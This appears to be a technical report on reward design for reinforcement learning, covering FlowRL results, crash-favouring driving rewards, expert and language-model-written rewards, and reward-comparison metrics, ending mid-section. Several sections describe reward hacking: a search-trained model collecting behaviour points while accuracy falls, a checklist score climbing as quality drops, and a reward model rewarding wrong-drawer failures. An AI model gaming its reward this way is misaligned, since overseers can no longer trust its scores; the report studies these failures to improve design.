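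They compared FlowRL with three standard algorithms, REINFORCE++, PPO and GRPO, on six sets of maths problems and several coding tests. The table shows average accuracy as a percentage. The maths columns show results for Qwen2.5 models with 32 billion and 7 billion parameters, and the last column shows results for a different 7-billion-parameter model on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark.

| Method | Maths, 32B | Maths, 7B | Code, 7B |
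|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.7 | 23.0 | 30.7 |
| REINFORCE++ | 27.1 | 31.5 | 30.5 |
| PPO | 43.3 | 32.0 | 35.1 |
| GRPO | 38.3 | 32.5 | 32.8 |
| FlowRL | 48.4 | 35.6 | 37.4 |

FlowRL did not score highest on every benchmark. On the AMC 2023 competition problems, the smaller FlowRL model scored 54.5%, while the three alternatives scored between 63% and 67%. The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to rate the diversity of each method's solutions, and FlowRL's rating was nearly twice that of PPO, the next most diverse method.

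It is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from distribution matching. GRPO, as Zhu and colleagues write it, also includes a KL penalty towards the starting model, so both methods balance reward against closeness to that model. FlowRL also corrects for training on responses from slightly older versions of the model. Without this correction, its average for the smaller model fell from 35.6% to 26.7%, below all three alternatives. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), which proposes a rival method, adds that FlowRL minimises the divergence with the policy as its first argument, and so can still neglect parts of its target.

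FlowRL's practical adjustments also change the target. To keep training stable, Zhu and colleagues divide log-probabilities by the length of the response, which they call a form of reward shaping. If the loss reached zero with fixed rewards, each response's log-probability would differ from the starting model's by an amount proportional to its length. Correct answers have to gain probability, so longer ones would gain more, as if the reward included a length bonus. Suppose the starting model is right 30% of the time, with the same 80/20 split, and the long answer has twice as many tokens. With no length penalty, the long answer's share of the correct answers would rise from 80% to 88%.

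Both FlowRL and GRPO also rescale rewards within each group of responses to the same prompt, by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose all eight responses in a group are correct and four are long. With a length penalty of 0.2, the rescaled rewards are +1 for the short responses and −1 for the long ones. A penalty of 0.002 produces the same rescaled rewards, so the developer's choice of weight makes no difference within such a group.

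### A score that held while accuracy fell

Verma gives a detailed account of a reward with several terms going wrong. In the book, published in July 2026, a model with 4 billion parameters learns to answer questions by searching a collection of documents. The reward was a weighted sum of five terms:

- correctness, measured by word overlap with the reference answer (a score from 0 to 1 called F1)
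- a bonus for answers supported by the retrieved passages, known as grounding
- a penalty for the number of searches
- a penalty for repeating similar searches
- a penalty for malformed search commands

Early in training, around step 500, the model's answers exactly matched the reference for an average of 26.8% of held-out questions. By step 1,000 this had fallen to 19.9%, although the training score was about 0.50 and the grounding measure was about 88%. Verma concludes that the model had learned to earn the points for good behaviour without getting the answer right.

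The book describes this behaviour partly as searching a lot, but its timeline records only about one search per question at step 1,000. The lower figure fits the two search penalties better, because a model can avoid both by searching once and giving an answer that shares words with whatever the search returns.

Training broke down around step 1,302 as responses grew too long and were cut off. Verma doubled the length limit, but training broke down again at step 1,416, which suggested that the limit was not the underlying cause.

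Verma attributes the problem to adding the reward terms together, rather than to their weights. Each behaviour term affects the score whether or not the answer is correct, so a score of 0.50 can come from half-right answers or from wrong answers that earn 0.5 points for behaviour. On this view, changing the weights only changes which combination of easy points the model collects.

The weights still matter. If the behaviour terms can change the total by at most 0.05, a policy that gives up 0.07 of F1 to improve them loses reward overall. Weights that small might be too weak to teach the behaviour, but the book's argument does not show that every choice of weights would fail.

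Verma's solution was to multiply the behaviour terms by a gate that depends on correctness:

reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (behaviour terms)

where σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0.5 at F1 = 0 to 0.73 at F1 = 1. A completely wrong answer earns nothing for being well grounded, and a perfect one gets 73% of the behaviour terms. If this reward were exponentiated, grounding would raise the probability only of answers that were at least partly right.

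The gate also removes the penalties from wrong answers, so when a model is going to be wrong anyway, searching twenty times doesn't lower its reward. Verma warns that if nearly every answer is wrong, the gate stays shut and the model learns nothing from the behaviour terms.

Further runs partly support this explanation. A version with no gate did worse than the gated one but did not collapse, so an additive reward does not always lead to collapse. Training on F1 alone collapsed, with the model making repeated, useless searches, so removing the shaping terms did not solve the problem either. Tests that removed one behaviour term at a time were unfinished.

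The measurements are also uncertain. Many of the project's early evaluations used only about 36 questions from each dataset. If both accuracy figures came from evaluations of that size on all six datasets, and the two tests were independent, the 6.9-point fall would be less than twice its standard error. Two later evaluations of another checkpoint, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, and this 7.7-point gap is larger than the fall. Verma had not resolved the difference.

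By the book's own formula, it would take about eight training runs with each form of the reward to show that the form causes a seven-point difference in accuracy, but the ablations report only one outcome per form. Results from one small model on one kind of task are enough to show that a total score can stay high while accuracy falls, but not how often this happens or whether a gate would prevent it in larger models.

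## How well do people and language models choose the weights?

Neither people nor language models choose weights reliably. Experts mostly use trial and error, and their rewards often contain serious mistakes, even for simple tasks. Language models can write and test many more rewards than a person can. Robots trained on those rewards score well on benchmarks, but some of the highest-scoring ones move in ways nobody wanted.

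### The usual practice

Designers usually write a weighted sum of terms, train an agent on it, watch what the agent does, adjust the weights and train again. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward this way. Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues chose the entropy coefficient for their robot hand in much the same way.

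A designer can learn something about the task by watching an agent, and then it makes sense to change the reward. More often, the designer adjusts the weights until one algorithm, trained for a certain time, behaves well. The weights may then suit that algorithm and training time better than they suit the task.

### Driving rewards that favour a crash

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. They studied ten closely and wrote to the authors for missing details. For eight of the ten, the researchers explained how they had designed the reward, and in every case they had adjusted a weighted sum by trial and error. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, its discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end an episode.

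Knox and colleagues then compared two outcomes that anyone could rank. In one, a car drives well for half its route and then crashes. In the other, it stays parked. They could estimate the total reward for both outcomes in nine of the ten publications, and in seven of those the crash earned more. (One of the seven was for a racing video game, where a crash hurts nobody.)

One of the seven comes from the paper that introduced CARLA, a driving simulator. Its reward at each step is

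Δd + 0.05 Δv − 0.00002 Δc − 2 Δs − 2 Δo

where Δ means the change since the last step. Here d is the distance travelled along the route in metres, v is the speed in kilometres per hour, and c is collision damage on a scale from 0 to 1. The last two terms, s and o, are the shares of the car that overlap the pavement and the wrong lane.

Suppose the route is 1 kilometre long and the car reaches 60 kilometres per hour. If it crashes halfway and ends up entirely in the wrong lane, it earns 500 for distance and 3 for speed. It loses 2 for leaving its lane and 0.00002 for being wrecked, so its total is about 501. A parked car earns 0, and a car that completes the route earns 1,003.

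The penalty for wrecking the car therefore equals the reward for 0.02 millimetres of progress. The parked car would score higher only if the weight on damage were above 501, about 25 million times its actual value. The agent has some reason to avoid crashing halfway, because a crash ends the episode and the agent loses the reward for the remaining 500 metres. But crashing one metre before its destination lowers its total only from 1,003 to 1,000.

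The speed term makes this worse. The changes in speed add up to the car's final speed, so a car that hits something at 60 kilometres per hour gets 2.5 more reward than one that first brakes to 10. Potential-based shaping has the same problem when the designer doesn't set the final potential to zero.

Another of the nine rewards, for a car crossing a junction, does score a parked car higher than a crash. It subtracts 0.01 for every 0.2-second step and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assume the crossing is 20 metres long and takes four seconds.

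| Outcome | Reward for time | Reward for outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses safely | −0.2 | +1 | 0.8 |
| Crashes halfway | −0.1 | −10 | −10.1 |
| Waits until the 20-second limit | −1 | 0 | −1 |

A safe crossing earns 1.8 more than waiting, and a crash earns 9.1 less. Crossing therefore earns more on average if the car crosses safely more than about five times per crash, which is equivalent to one crash every 0.11 kilometres. To make the car wait unless it could average 1,000 kilometres between crashes, the designers would have to raise the collision penalty from 10 to about 90,000. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old.

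These totals depend on guesses about routes and speeds, and they leave out discounting, which nearly all the publications used in training. Designers can also choose a small collision penalty deliberately, because an agent that crashes often early in training may learn never to move if the penalty is large. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the agent improves, much as Bohlinger and Peters did for walking robots, but the designer still has to decide what that value is.

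### Thirty experts and four numbers

The driving study examined finished reward functions. Booth and colleagues watched people design them, giving 30 participants an hour each with a much simpler problem. The participants came from four American research universities and had used, researched or studied reinforcement learning in depth. Most were PhD students.

The task takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible not hungry. Participants chose an algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They could train agents and revise their choices, and the ten best results earned a $10 bonus.

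The researchers calculated the best policy for each submitted reward and checked whether it solved the task, so poor training could not cause a reward to fail. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed with food and water in neighbouring corners, but only 14 passed with them in opposite corners. Although the instructions asked for a reward that worked in every layout, the other 16 participants (53%) wrote one whose best policy failed in at least one layout.

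Every available algorithm could learn from a reward of 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise, but 97% of participants added some shaping.

The most common mistake was to rate how good each state is without considering how the ratings add up over time. One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and being both was worst, and chose these numbers:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
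|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

The best policy for this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking looks sensible. Suppose the food is nine steps away, the longest distance on the smaller of the study's two grids. On a lucky trip, the agent walks to the food without getting thirsty, eats for ten steps, then walks back hungry and thirsty. It earns 2.7 on the way there, 10 while eating and −9 on the way back, an average of 0.13 per step. An agent that stays at the water earns 0.3 per step when it isn't thirsty, and would still average 0.17 if it were thirsty a tenth of the time.

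Distribution matching would exponentiate the same four numbers, giving a target in which the agent is hungry only a third of the time. No policy could achieve that with food and water so far apart, because the agent gets thirsty after ten steps on average and needs nine to reach the food. Rating states by how good they are therefore produces a poor target too. A designer would need to estimate how often the agent can and should be in each state.

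People without technical training make similar mistakes. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) showed participants videos of simple robot tasks and asked them to write a reward that would produce the same behaviour. Participants also specified goals by listing the facts that should be true at the end. In the main version of the study, 47% of the rewards and 18% of the goals were correct. In two revised versions, 67% of the rewards were correct, as were about the same share of the goals. Rewards were no harder to get right than goals, but a third to about half of them were wrong, even though the tasks had no randomness and only six or seven facts to consider.

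A separate group saw a finished reward and chose which of three videos matched it, and 91% of their answers were correct. Choosing from three options is easier than writing a reward, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that people can often recognise what a simple reward will produce even when they would struggle to write the reward themselves.

The experts' rewards also failed more often in the harder layout than in the easier one. This fits the view in *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), which treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants in the situations the designer had in mind. In new situations, its agent considers other objectives that could have led to the same reward, and plans cautiously.

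### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

Even a reward whose best policy is correct can fail with a particular learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues studied 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct in at least the easiest layout. They retrained agents on every reward these participants had tried, using standard versions of three algorithms. For 15 of the 22 (68%), at least one discarded reward clearly beat the submitted one with at least one algorithm. They call this overfitting the reward.

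The threshold for "clearly" was low. A discarded reward only had to give the agent 20,000 more steps without hunger over 5,000 training episodes, an average of four per 200-step episode, with at least one of the three algorithms. The 68% therefore shows how often experts passed over a reward that would have suited some algorithm better. Many of their final choices may still have worked adequately.

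Some differences were much larger. One participant tried the rewards −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and 1. With DDQN, an algorithm that uses a neural network to estimate future reward, these gave about 28 steps without hunger per episode. The participant finally submitted −5, 15, 5 and 100, which gave about 0.2 steps. Dividing the second set by 100 gives −0.05, 0.15, 0.05 and 1, which is close to the first, so the size of the numbers probably caused the failure. Multiplying every reward by 100 does not change the best policy, but the network has to learn totals 100 times as large with the same training settings. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) cites earlier evidence that algorithms can be very sensitive to reward scaling.

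The discount can have a similar effect. One reward gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 1,000 training runs at each discount, a simple algorithm called Q-learning averaged about 47 steps without hunger per episode with a discount of 0.8, but only about 6 with a discount of 0.99. An agent that is always hungry has an expected discounted total of −5 at 0.8 and about −100 at 0.99. Q-learning's estimates often start near zero, in which case they need far more experience to reach −100 than −5.

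Algorithms also differ in how they explore and in which experience they learn from. The reward with the largest gap between algorithms in the study gave 0.2 to an agent that was hungry but not thirsty. With this reward, DDQN scored 232,055, while A2C, which learns only from its latest behaviour, scored 107. A2C may have settled early on drinking for a steady 0.2 and rarely tried anything else. But the researchers had picked out this reward because of its large gap. In 30 new runs with each algorithm, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, a smaller but still large gap.

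Differences like these were common across the wider experiments. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well Q-learning did with each, then changed the discount or the learning rate and ranked them again. Correlations between the rankings ranged from 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Rankings from four algorithms agreed no better overall on 107 rewards that the experts had written. Of the six correlations between pairs of algorithms, the highest was 0.25 and four were slightly negative. Chance accounts for some of the disagreement, because the researchers trained only ten agents per reward and rewards with similar results can easily swap places.

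Booth and colleagues recommend keeping two rewards, one that defines the task and another that helps the algorithm learn. Distribution matching makes it harder to separate these roles, because rescaling a reward to help the algorithm also changes the target unless the designer rescales the entropy coefficient by the same factor.

### Language models that write and revise rewards

Language models can now carry out much of this trial and error. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes a typical loop in which a model writes a reward as code, a short training run tests it, and the model revises the code based on the success rate and a diagnosis of what went wrong. The resulting rewards are often still weighted sums. *MLREF* (2026), for example, builds each reward as a linear combination of modules from a shared pool.

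The most thorough comparison so far is *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026). It tested six published reward-design methods on simulated robot tasks ranging from pressing a button to walking on two legs. Each search had five rounds. In five of the methods, the language model wrote eight reward functions per round and the researchers trained a policy on each, for a total of 40 per search. The model could not see the benchmark's own reward function.

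Much of the benefit comes from trying several rewards and keeping the best. In one round on the button task, the same model wrote eight rewards that all passed the initial checks. The policies trained on them had success rates from 0% to 89%.

A method called REvolve, which keeps several groups of rewards and combines good ones, did best on three of the four sets of tasks. None of the other methods consistently beat the rest. The researchers also tested 30 individual design choices, some from earlier papers and some their own, and only four clearly helped:

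- testing the version of a policy that earned the most training reward, instead of the last version
- giving the model a summary of the results
- ranking rewards by task success
- showing the model the last four turns of its work

Later rounds improved the results less and less. The researchers think this is because most of the rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the coefficients without changing the structure much. That is plausible, but they did not measure it directly. They did find that, by a standard measure of reward distance, the rewards generally moved no closer to the benchmark's own reward over five rounds. But a reward can change a great deal and stay equally far from another one, so this doesn't show that only the coefficients changed.

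Revising rewards after seeing results still helped with some harder tasks. The researchers limited one method to 16 rewards and varied how many the model wrote before seeing any results. This number made little difference on seven of ten robot-arm tasks. On the other three (opening a drawer, inserting a peg and moving an object to a target), writing all 16 at once gave the worst results.

The researchers then searched over the methods themselves, trying 24 combinations of design choices. This produced two new methods that ranked first and second overall, even excluding the tasks used to develop them. Automated search is good at raising benchmark scores, but those scores may not measure everything the designer wants.

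### High scores and strange movements

To see what the scores meant, two of the researchers watched 257 video clips of trained robots. They rated whether each robot had completed its task and, for most clips, whether it had done so naturally, meaning in the way they expected.

On the walking and crawling tasks for a simulated humanoid, 9 of 67 policies earned at least 75% of the benchmark's reward. The raters judged all nine unnatural, and some of the humanoids flailed wildly. The researchers also wrote two simple controllers by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and both earned comparable rewards. The benchmark's reward therefore permits unnatural movement, so the learning algorithms aren't the only cause.

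People wrote that reward, and it is more careful than many. For walking, it multiplies scores for an upright posture, a speed of one metre per second and low effort, so a robot cannot make up for falling over by saving energy. Doubling any of these scores would double every policy's total and leave the ranking of policies unchanged. A designer could rule out backward hopping only by changing what the reward measures.

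In another task, a robot arm had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy earned at least 75% of the benchmark's reward even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The reward already included contact force, but a single dangerous moment probably had little effect on a total over 1,000 steps. The policy scored poorly on a separate reward that the benchmark provides to represent human preferences.

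The ratings come from only two people, who also wrote the study. They did not know which method had produced each clip, but they knew what the study was about. On the roughly 20 clips that both rated, their scores had a correlation of 0.83 for completion but only 0.54 for naturalness. The result for humanoids is more secure, because 70 of 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible score. However, the researchers chose clips to cover a range of scores, so "nine out of nine" does not show how often high-scoring robots in general move strangely. Across all the tasks, the raters judged 75 clips largely successful and 11 of those very unnatural.

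Video also made some tasks hard to judge. The completion ratings correlated with benchmark scores at 0.78 on simple arm tasks, but only 0.36 on the assistive tasks, where contact force is hard to see. Some of the automated methods use a language model to judge still frames from such videos. Its ratings were furthest from the benchmark scores for the best policies, so it is least useful when a search is close to a good result.

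### What more search can fix

There is a strong case for searching over more weights when the reward terms cover what matters and the designer has a trustworthy measure of success. The experts working on the food and water task had such a measure, yet many discarded a reward that an automated comparison across algorithms would have kept. Search could also have found a larger collision penalty for the driving rewards, but only if the measure guiding it counted crashes heavily enough.

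Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that some of these values can come from outside the training process. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. With money as the common unit, the designer would not need to tune weights between collisions, fuel and delays. Someone would still have to put a price on outcomes such as a frightened passenger.

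Other failures do not depend on the weights. Knox and colleagues consider a term that rewards a car for the share of its route it completes. A car that always stops halfway averages 50%, and so does one that finishes half its trips and declines the rest. Passengers would much prefer the second car, but both get the same average reward from this term, whatever its weight. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes measuring how well a reward's ranking of behaviours matches a person's. This could reveal such a mismatch before training, provided the person's stated preferences are accurate.

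More search can make a flawed measure a worse guide, as happened with the more capable agents that Pan and colleagues trained. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a similar case in language models trained on a checklist score. On medical questions, a separate measure of quality rose with the checklist score at first, then peaked at 31% and declined while the checklist score climbed to 72%. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* predicts that better automated methods will widen the gap between score and natural movement unless they also optimise for naturalness.

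Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues chose the entropy coefficient for their robot hand by how evenly the hand covered the handle's angles. Under the printed formula, the value they chose almost cancels the target distribution's terms for slow joints and a normal posture. In a larger automated search with the same measure, restoring those terms would not in itself have improved the score.

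## How can a shaped target be checked against what was intended?

A designer can check a shaped target by calculating how much time it assigns to a few important situations, such as "block on the floor", and comparing the results with numbers written down beforehand. Designers can easily skip this step because training works without it. Researchers have also built tools that compare reward functions with each other or with people's preferences. These tools can catch a reversed preference, but they mostly ignore the overall size of the weights, which matters a lot when an agent matches a target. One of these tools can even rate a reversed target above the correct one.

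### Three questions that need separate answers

A designer can check whether the written target matches the intention, whether the policy matches the written target, and whether the robot's behaviour matches the intention. Passing one of these checks does not guarantee passing the others.

Suppose the designer wants the two-room robot to spend 70% of its time in the workshop, but sets the workshop bonus too high and so writes an 84/16 target. If the entropy coefficient happens to be 2, it flattens the target back to 70/30, and the robot behaves as intended, but only because the two mistakes cancel. When someone later resets the coefficient to 1, the robot starts spending 84% of its time in the workshop, although nobody has edited the target.

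Behaviour can be wrong even when the target is correct and the policy matches it well. The robot can split its time 70/30 and still visit the storeroom too late for a delivery. Mutti and colleagues showed that a policy can match the target on average over many episodes but fail to match it in the few that someone runs. High scores can also come from strange movement. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites nine high-scoring policies for simulated humanoids, all of which looked unnatural to human raters.

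The success rate can also rise when the shaped target differs from what was intended. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using rewards from Robometer, a model that scores camera images of each attempt. Developers usually trust such a model if it scores successes above failures and the success rate rises during training. Both were true here. Success rose from 17% to 27% of attempts, but failures in which the arm opened the wrong drawer rose from 14% to 25%. On a real arm, these failures rose from 8% to 24% of trials.

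Robometer passed the usual accuracy test because most failures were easy to spot. It scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but it scored a success above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time, little better than guessing.

### A procedure for checking the written target

A designer can compare a target with the intention before any training:

1. Evaluate each term, multiplied by its weight, in a state that is clearly good and in one that is clearly bad.
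2. Exponentiate the difference to see how many times as likely the target makes one state as the other.
3. Add up the density on a coarse grid, or draw samples from it.
4. Compare the share of each named region with the designer's own number.
5. Remove one term at a time and repeat the calculation.

If the entropy coefficient isn't 1, the designer should first divide every weight by it. Writing down the intended shares before calculating anything also helps, because almost any result can look reasonable afterwards.

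The first step takes minutes and would have revealed the sign error in the printed Fetch formula, which rewards a block for being off the table. Including the weight matters because a negative weight turns a penalty into a bonus.

The later steps catch errors that look harmless in the formula. Suppose a robot works on a floor of 100 squares, with 20 in the workshop, 75 in the storeroom and 5 at the top of a staircase. The designer wants it to spend 70% of its time in the workshop, 30% in the storeroom and at most 0.1% by the stairs. The reward adds 1 in the workshop, subtracts 4 by the stairs and subtracts 2 on the 15 workshop squares where people work. Every sign is correct, but the target gives these shares:

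| Terms included | Workshop | Storeroom | Stairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 20% | 80% | 0.1% |
| Without the workshop bonus | 9% | 91% | 0.1% |
| Without the penalty near people | 42% | 58% | 0.1% |
| Without the stairs penalty | 19% | 76% | 5% |

With all three terms, the workshop gets about the same share as it would with none, because the bonus and the penalty near people cancel out. Removing that penalty raises the share only to 42%, so the bonus is also too small for such a small room.

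Raising the bonus from 1 to 3.2 gives the intended 70/30 split. But repeating the calculation for smaller regions shows that the robot should now spend half its time on the five workshop squares without people, and 20% on the squares with people. The designer may not want that either, and can change it before training a robot.

### Why designers skip the calculation

Training never needs the total density, so the training program runs normally whether or not anyone has worked out what the target says.

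The calculation is also hard when the state has many numbers. A grid with ten intervals for each of the Fetch arm's 28 numbers would have 10²⁸ cells. Terms that share no coordinates define independent parts of the target, so a designer can check each part alone. Some coordinates can also be calculated from others, which leaves fewer to vary. In Fetch, a designer can vary the block and gripper positions and calculate the difference between them.

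The designer can check the rest by drawing samples, which doesn't require knowing the density's total over all states. The Metropolis algorithm, a standard method, starts in one state and repeatedly proposes a small random change. It accepts any change that raises the density, and accepts other changes with a probability equal to the ratio of the new density to the old one. The states it passes through eventually follow the target distribution.

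The algorithm can take a long time to sample every likely region. If two likely regions are separated by states with a penalty of 20, it accepts a step into the gap about once in 485 million proposals, so it will probably never cross, and its samples will show only one of the regions. Checking rare states also takes many samples. To be 95% confident that the robot should spend at most 0.1% of its time by the stairs, a designer needs about 3,000 independent samples with none there.

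### Predicting shares from a starting policy

When the target is a starting policy multiplied by an exponentiated reward, as in language-model training, the designer can skip the grid and use attempts by the starting policy. Luo and colleagues label each attempt by its outcome and score it with the reward. The target's share for outcome c is then

p*(c) = p₀(c) × E[exp(r/β) | c] / E[exp(r/β)]

where p₀(c) is the outcome's share under the starting policy and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from that policy. When β is large, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all attempts.

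In the drawer task, the average reward was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 across all attempts. Training should therefore make both outcomes more common and attempts in which little happens less common. If every attempt received the average reward for its outcome, then with β at 0.5, success would rise from roughly 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from roughly 14% to 23%, which is close to what training produced.

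Luo and colleagues used the rule to predict whether wrong-object failures would increase in nine sets of training runs, and all nine predictions were correct. They made seven of them before training. The check takes between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 in a single training run. It requires some judgement. In a second task, where stacking the wrong cube directly replaced stacking the right one, they had to compare those two outcomes with each other rather than with the overall average.

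The method can't reveal an outcome that the starting policy never produces, and the designer has to think of "wrong drawer" as a category before anyone can count it.

### What Lee and colleagues measured

In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the measures used to choose the training settings often covered only part of the target:

| Experiment | What the written target covers | Measure used to choose settings |
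|---|---|---|
| Hallways | Being at the end of a hallway | Entropy of the agent's position |
| Fetch, uniform | Block on the table, gripper close to it, small actions | Entropy of block and gripper positions |
| Fetch, left half | The same, with more time on the left | Two distances from the target, for block and gripper positions |
| D'Claw hand | Valve angle, joint speed, joint position | Entropy of the valve angle |

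For D'Claw, neither this measure nor the hardware tests covered the speed and posture terms, so the published results show that the hand explored the valve's angles, but not that it matched the shaped target.

In two of the experiments, the entropy measure conflicts with the target. In the hallways, entropy is highest when the agent spreads its time evenly over the floor, but the target is for it to be at the ends. In Fetch, entropy is highest when the gripper's position is independent of the block's. If the region that counts as "close" fills a quarter of the gripper's space, a policy that matched the closeness term perfectly would score about 0.12 lower than one that ignored it.

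The number of samples also limits these measures. Lee and colleagues ran each trained Fetch policy for 50,000 steps and sorted positions into bins 5 centimetres wide. If they binned all six position coordinates together, with ten bins for each, there would be a million combinations. A perfectly even spread would then have an entropy of 13.8, but an estimate from 50,000 steps can't exceed 10.8. The left-half experiment used bins only 1 centimetre wide. One of its two distances, KL(p* || ρ), is infinite if the policy misses even one bin that the target includes, so the result depends on how the researchers treated empty bins.

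Lee and colleagues did use samples to stand in for the target, but they drew them from a different distribution. They needed 10,000 example states to train GAIL, the imitation method they used for comparison. For D'Claw, they drew the valve angle uniformly from its full range and all the other numbers in each state uniformly from −10 to 10. If the joint angles are in radians, this range covers more than one and a half turns in each direction, whereas the shaped target favours joints near their starting positions.

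The Fetch experiments tried two ways of drawing the gripper's position, and neither resulting distribution looks much like a target in which "the arm should be close to the object". The first drew each coordinate uniformly from −10 to 10. A sample then has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of counting as close to the block, so the 10,000 examples probably contained none that did. The second used a Gaussian centred on the block with a standard deviation of 1, which puts 0.8% of the samples close to it.

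These choices affect the comparison with GAIL. In the final D'Claw version, GAIL's classifier received only the valve state, which avoids the unrealistic joint angles but also drops the posture term. In the final Fetch version, it received the full state, including combinations of values that no arm can produce. GAIL's poor results there are little evidence of how well imitation would work with samples from the real target.

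### Right shares, wrong combinations

A policy can match a target on every coordinate and still get the combinations wrong. Suppose a designer wants the block to be on the left half of the table 50% of the time, and the gripper to be on the same side as the block 90% of the time. A trained robot does the opposite and keeps its gripper on the other side:

| | Gripper on left | Gripper on right |
|---|---|---|
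| Block on left | Wanted 45%, got 5% | Wanted 5%, got 45% |
| Block on right | Wanted 5%, got 45% | Wanted 45%, got 5% |

The block and the gripper are each on the left 50% of the time in both cases, so separate charts of their positions would match perfectly, with a KL divergence of zero for each. But the divergence for combinations of the two positions is 1.76, because the robot spends 90% of its time in arrangements that should take up 10%.

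The divergence for a single coordinate is never larger than the divergence for the whole state, so a bad match on one coordinate proves a bad match overall. A good match on one coordinate is little evidence that the whole state matches. Checking pairs of coordinates helps, but 28 coordinates make 378 pairs, and a policy can match the target on every pair and still get combinations of three wrong.

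It is more efficient to check the reward terms themselves, because each term already combines the coordinates that the designer thought belonged together. In this example, a term for "gripper on the same side as the block" would average 0.9 under the target and 0.1 under the policy. If the averages agree for every term in the target, then E_ρ[log p*(s)] is the same as it would be under the target, and the divergence reduces to

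KL(ρ || p*) = H(p*) − H(ρ)

The policy then differs from the target only in that the states it visits are less varied. Measuring this difference still requires estimating the state entropy, which is the hard part when states have many dimensions.

*A Kernelized Stein Discrepancy for Goodness-of-fit Tests and Model Evaluation* (2016) gives a test for whole states that compares samples with an unnormalised density using only the slope of its logarithm, so the density's total isn't needed. The test suits smooth penalties on speed or distance, but not terms that switch between 0 and 1, such as the Fetch terms for the block being on the table and the gripper being close. The slope of those terms is zero everywhere except at the boundary, so the test can't distinguish a weight of 20 from a weight of 1.

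### Comparing one reward with another

Designers often test a reward by training an agent and watching what it does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that this test can reject a good reward because the learning algorithm failed, or pass a bad one because its top-ranked state happens to be right. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the reward ranks A first, C second and B third. The agent goes to A and passes the test. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least preferred state.

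Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance between two rewards, called EPIC, that requires no training. It first removes any potential-based shaping by replacing each reward R with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

where A, S and S′ are actions and states drawn at random. It then calculates the correlation between the two converted rewards over a chosen set of transitions:

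distance = √( (1 − correlation) / 2 )

The distance between two rewards is 0 if they agree perfectly and 1 if they are exact opposites. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits how much an agent loses by following the best policy for the wrong reward, if the transitions chosen for the comparison cover what the agent will do.

EPIC needs a reference reward, but a designer who had the correct reward would use it directly. In practice, EPIC is more useful for comparing two versions of a target, such as the versions before and after an edit, or two that engineers wrote independently.

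EPIC has a more serious limitation when an agent matches a target. For targets that depend only on the state, the conversion subtracts an average, so EPIC depends only on the correlation between the two log-densities. With two rooms, that correlation is always 1 or −1 unless a target is uniform. EPIC therefore puts a 52.5/47.5 target at distance zero from a 99/1 target. This is correct for a reward maximiser, because the robot should stay in the workshop either way. But if the robot matches its target, its share of time in the workshop differs by 46.5 percentage points between the two. A designer could keep the conversion but compare the sizes of the resulting numbers instead of taking their correlation.

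EPIC can also miss an error in states that the chosen transitions leave out. To show this, Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage, which is correct almost everywhere but gives more reward at a false goal behind a wall. Its distance from the correct reward was 0.00005 on an expert's movements and 0.397 on a mixture of expert and random movements. An agent trained on Mirage did about as badly as those trained on the worst rewards in the study. Similarly, comparing two Fetch targets on episodes where the block never falls would not reveal a reversed sign on the term for falling.

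Later measures fix other problems with EPIC. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) warns that EPIC can evaluate a learned reward on transitions unlike its training data, where the reward's values are unreliable. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) object that EPIC's guarantee covers only optimal policies, which trained agents rarely have. Their distances take the dynamics into account and limit the loss for any pair of policies. But like EPIC, these distances divide out the reward's overall scale, so they have the same blind spot for a matched target.

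### Comparing a reward with someone's preferences

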